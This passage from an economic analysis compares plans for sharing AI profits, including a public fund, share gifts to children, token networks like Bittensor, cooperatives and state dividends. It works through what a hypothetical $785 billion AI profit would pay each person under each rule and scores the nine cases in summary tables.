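| Who gets nothing | People outside the US | Not yet known | Adults, and perhaps children with unclaimed accounts |
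| Can recipients sell the shares? | No, and neither can the fund | Only if the fund hands out shares | Yes, after at most five years |
| Who votes them | Seven commissioners | Not yet known | Too few votes to matter |
| Status in late November 2026 | In committee | Awaiting stockholders | Awaiting transfer |

Only a compulsory transfer comes near the scale of the problem. Sanders's fund would hold about 390 times as much as the SpaceX gift, and companies have no reason to voluntarily give up close to half of their stock. For the same reason, they will fight his plan hardest.

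The gift to children excludes the people the wage argument is about. A 45-year-old call center worker who loses a job to a chatbot gets no shares, though the worker's children may. Those children would have a firmer claim to their shares than Alaskans have to next year's dividend, because shares in a child's own account are the child's property and legislators can't quietly spend them on something else. But the children could sell their shares at 18, whereas Alaskans can't sell their future dividends.

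### Whether a blockchain would help

None of these plans uses a token or a blockchain, and using one would probably not make much difference at any step. World took three years to verify 18 million people, while the US government opened more than 60 million accounts in a few months because it already had the children's Social Security numbers.

A smart contract could pay out a fixed share of the money automatically, without the yearly vote that remains a problem in Alaska. But it can only divide money that it receives. The dividends would come from companies subject to American law, and Congress could order the commission to stop sending them to the contract if it wanted the money for something else. A constitutional amendment would bind legislators far better than a smart contract.

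Tokens could also record each person's share of Sanders's fund. If people could sell their tokens, many would, and large investors would end up receiving the payments. Tokens that couldn't be sold would serve the same purpose as a list kept by the Treasury.

The exception is payment across borders. If Anthropic's "specific populations" included workers in Manila, dollar tokens and a registry like World's might be the easiest way to pay them, provided the Philippine regulator allowed it.

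## One sum of AI profit divided under each arrangement

The token networks, cooperatives and public funds are hard to compare because they have very different amounts of money. Suppose each had the same yearly profit from AI and had to pay all of it out. How much a person got would then depend only on the rule for dividing it.

### The sum

This section assumes an AI profit equal to 5 percent of what US employers pay in wages and benefits. The St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026) puts that pay at annual rates of $15.60 trillion, $15.78 trillion and $15.94 trillion in the last three quarters of 2025. An older release, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *National Income* (2025), gives $15.51 trillion for the first quarter. The four quarters average $15.7 trillion, so the profit is $785 billion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Income* (2026) gives $15.77 trillion on a slightly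 different measure, and using that figure would add about $13 to each adult's equal share.

The United States had 269.8 million adults in July 2025, according to the US Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years and Older* (2026).

The 5 percent is an illustration, and many AI companies still make no profit. Employees receive about half of gross domestic income (everything the economy earns, before subtracting wear on buildings and equipment), so moving this sum from pay to profit would lower their share by about 2.5 percentage points.

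### Equal shares

Divided equally among adults, the $785 billion comes to $2,910 each per year. Two adults would get $5,820, nearly all of the $6,000 that the household in the earlier examples lost.

If children also received a share, as they do in Alaska, each of the country's 341.8 million residents would get $2,297, a couple $4,594, and a family of four $9,187. If the money went instead to the billion people World hopes to verify, each would get $785, about five months' pay for someone who earns $5 a day.

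An airdrop can also pay equal amounts, but to addresses rather than people. If farmers, who each control many addresses, held 22 percent of the addresses, as one estimate suggests for the large groups in Arbitrum's airdrop, each real adult with one address would get about $2,270.

An equal share would replace little of a lost wage. Someone who lost a $60,000 job would receive $2,910, or less than three weeks' pay. The same $785 billion would pay 13 million people $60,000 each, but somebody would have to decide who had lost a job to AI.

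### Payment by tokens held

Now let the money follow tokens. If the top 1 percent of adults receive a share s of the profit P, and there are N adults, then

average payment to everyone else = (1 − s) × P ÷ (0.99 × N)

In Bittensor's median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake but received only 24 percent of the rewards. Dividing the profit by stake (s = 0.9) gives each adult in the top 1 percent about $262,000 and everyone else an average of $294. If the profit followed rewards instead, everyone else would get an average of about $2,230.

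These averages assume, generously, that every adult holds tokens. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that 9 percent of American adults bought cryptocurrency or held it as an investment in 2025, though its online survey may have overstated that share. If only that 9 percent held tokens, and the top 1 percent of holders owned 90 percent of the tokens, the other holders would average about $3,270 each and about 245 million adults would get nothing.

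An average for 99 percent of adults also hides large differences among them. Trammell and Patel give 2023 figures in which the top 1 percent of households owned 54 percent of public stocks. If the profit were divided in proportion to stock ownership, the other 99 percent of adults would average about $1,350. But the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) puts the poorer half's share of equities and mutual funds at 1.1 percent, so those adults would average $64. If the tokens outside the top 1 percent were as unevenly spread as stocks are, the $294 average would mean about $14 for an adult in the poorer half.

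Even the $14 depends on how the large holders vote. With 90 percent of the tokens, they would have 90 percent of the votes in most DAOs and could keep the whole profit in the treasury.

### Payment by work or use

A worker cooperative divides its surplus in proportion to pay. If AI has already moved the $785 billion out of wages, leaving $14.9 trillion of pay, workers would receive 5.3 cents for each dollar of pay.

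If AI had cut everyone's pay by 5 percent, this rule would replace all the lost pay. A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $57,000 would get $3,000 back. But if AI eliminated one call center worker's job and left a colleague's pay at $60,000, the colleague would receive an extra $3,158 and the laid-off worker nothing.

A customer cooperative would refund the profit in proportion to what each customer spent. If profit were a quarter of what customers paid, a laid-off worker with a $200 subscription would get back $50. Helium and Grass pay people for the traffic their equipment carries, so someone without a connection gets nothing.

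| How the $785 billion is divided | Arrangement | Typical payment | Laid-off adult who owns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among adults | Sanders's fund or a state dividend, if limited to adults | $2,910 | $2,910 |
| By token rewards | Bittensor's miners and validators | $2,230 on average outside the top 1% | $0 |
| By shares owned | Ordinary or tokenized shares | $1,350 on average outside the top 1% | $0 |
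| By tokens held | Bittensor's stakers, UNI holders | $294 on average outside the top 1% | $0 |
| By pay | Worker cooperative | $3,158 on pay of $60,000 | $0 |
| By spending | Customer cooperative | 25 cents per dollar spent | $0, or $50 with a $200 subscription |

### The assets behind the payments

Somebody has to own assets that produce the $785 billion. At a payout of 5 percent a year, about what Alaska's fund sends the state, that takes

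$785 billion ÷ 0.05 = $15.7 trillion

or $58,200 per adult. AI companies may pay out much less. At 1 percent, the assets would have to be worth $78.5 trillion, more than the roughly $55 trillion that, according to CBS News, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned in the third quarter of 2025.

Bittensor, the token network closest to the AI industry, is tiny by comparison. The $3.4 billion at which Maymin valued all TAO in March 2026 comes to about $13 per American adult. A 5 percent payout on that would be 63 cents a year. By September 7 the price had fallen from $345 to $264.83, according to Bevah (2026), in *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today*. (The price had just risen 8 percent.)

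All the world's crypto assets together would not be enough either. They were worth $1.718 trillion on the morning of December 5, 2026 (Berkowitz 2026, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*), or 11 percent of the assets needed. If Americans owned all of them and they paid 5 percent, each adult would get about $318. But people all over the world own them, and Bitcoin, the largest, pays no income. Even at the market's peak of about $4.4 trillion in the fall of 2025, they would have supplied little more than a quarter of the assets needed.

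Sanders's $7 trillion fund would come closer but would still hold less than half of the required assets. The wealthiest 1 percent of households held $28.3 trillion in shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). A public fund of the necessary size would equal 55 percent of those holdings.

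The crypto crash is also relevant to whether tokens can protect people against AI. The Express Tribune's *Crypto market value plunges below $2tr* (2026) traces the fall to a joint warning from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and other companies, which urged organizations to adopt encryption that quantum computers can't break. Berkowitz adds that the major AI labs are widely reported to have made large advances in this area recently. Blockchains use cryptography to establish who may spend a token, so breaking it could let a thief take people's holdings. Ray Yang, who runs the Singapore company WasabiCard, told reporters there was no public evidence that existing AI or quantum computers threatened crypto's encryption.

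Even so, the fear reduced the market's value by more than $420 billion in a week. The households in Chen's model buy AI stocks because those stocks pay more after a sudden leap in AI. Tokens lost value when investors worried about such a leap, which is the opposite of what a worker would need.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Start again with the case in which the top 1 percent hold 90 percent of the tokens and everyone else averages $294.

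Everyone's amount rises in proportion to AI profit. If the profit doubled to $1.57 trillion, the $294 would become $588. For growth alone to raise the $294 to $2,910, the profit would have to reach $7.8 trillion, about half of all US pay.

Spreading the tokens more evenly raises the average payment much more. Each percentage point of the tokens that moves from the top 1 percent to everyone else adds $29, as much as a 10 percent larger AI sector would. If the top 1 percent held 31.7 percent of the tokens, the same as their share of American wealth, everyone else would receive about $2,010 on average. But few of the networks that researchers have measured are close to that distribution. Lui and Sun found that the top 1 percent of wallets held less than half of the stake in only three of Bittensor's 64 subnets, and the lowest share was 38 percent.

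Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile to make takeovers harder. If payments also followed capped stake, the top 12 percent of wallets would all receive the same amount. The top 1 percent would then receive at most a twelfth of the money, and the other 99 percent would average at least $2,690. As with a cap on DAO votes, large holders could evade the cap by splitting their stake among many wallets.

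Selling has a smaller effect on the average. If half of the small holders sold their tokens to the top 1 percent, those who kept theirs would still get $294, but the average for the 99 percent would fall to $147. At a 5 percent payout, each seller's tokens would be worth about $5,880. The large holders would need $785 billion to buy them all, equal to 13 months of their own income from the network.

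Selling matters more if everyone starts with an equal share of the tokens. Each adult would have $58,200 in tokens, and if half sold, buyers would need $7.85 trillion. The richest 1 percent would have to give up more than a quarter of their shares and funds to pay for the tokens. The sellers would almost certainly get much less than $58,200, since prices fall when so many people sell at once. The average yearly payment to people outside the top 1 percent would drop from $2,910 to about $1,455.

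Many people would have good reason to sell. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 37 percent of adults would not have paid an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash or its equivalent, and 7 percent said they would sell something to cover it. Withdrawal rules seem to help people keep their savings. Among people who weren't retired, 9 percent of those laid off in the past year had cashed out money from a retirement account, compared with 4 percent of the others. More than half of Uniswap's recipients, by contrast, gave up at least part of their tokens, though that figure covers a different period and different people.

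Of the three assumptions, concentration changes the average the most. Lowering it from 90 percent to 24 percent multiplies the average by 7.6, while doubling the AI sector multiplies the average by two and selling half the small stakes halves it. A laid-off worker who never received tokens gets nothing in every version.

### The nine cases against the five tests

In the example, every arrangement had the money and had to pay it out. The table shows how each had actually done by early December 2026. For the 2026 plans, which haven't paid anyone yet, it shows what their terms would provide.

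| Case | Income from AI | Claim to the money | Reach beyond the industry | Retention | Control by small holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airdrops | None at the exchanges and similar services studied | Usually votes only; UNI gained a token burn in 2025 | Poor: past users | Poor: more than half of Uniswap recipients gave up at least part | Poor: votes follow tokens |
| DAO voting | None at the DAOs studied | Whatever large voters approve | Poor: average turnout of 6.3% of tokens | Votes leave with sold tokens | Poor: fewer than ten delegates had a majority in 17 of 21 DAOs |
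| World | None from AI companies' profits | None | Good: 18 million people verified by Orb | Unmeasured; selling at once paid best on average | Poor: the foundation oversees the treasury |
| Bittensor | Some: about $5.3 million a year at Chutes | Indirect, through token buybacks | Poor: about 24,600 miner places | Unmeasured; new tokens shrink unstaked holdings | Poor: a few validators dominate |
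| Home devices | Grass reports some; Helium's comes from phone carriers | Helium burns tokens; Grass users have no claim | Good for Grass, fair for Helium | Poor: about 1% of HNT addresses hold $515 or more | Poor: owners of 6.7% of HNT could vote on new tokens |
| Tokenized shares | Indirect, through share prices | A contract with an intermediary | Poor: people with money to invest | Unmeasured; some issuers restrict sales | None for private-company tokens |
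| Cooperatives | No published results from selling data or computing to AI companies | Strong: members share the surplus | Members only | Strong until members leave or retire | Good: one vote each, though New York's directors delayed an election |
| State funds | Small part of a broad portfolio | Weak: legislators set Alaska's dividend, and Norway pays none | Nearly all residents, nobody abroad | Strong: nobody can sell a future dividend | Fair: one vote each, but legislators can cut payments |
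| 2026 plans | AI company shares, with few dividends so far | Strong for SpaceX shares, weak for Sanders's dividend, none for Anthropic's fund | Everyone in America (Sanders), children (SpaceX), undecided (Anthropic) | Strong for Sanders's fund; children can eventually sell | Seven commissioners (Sanders), too few votes (SpaceX), undecided (Anthropic) |
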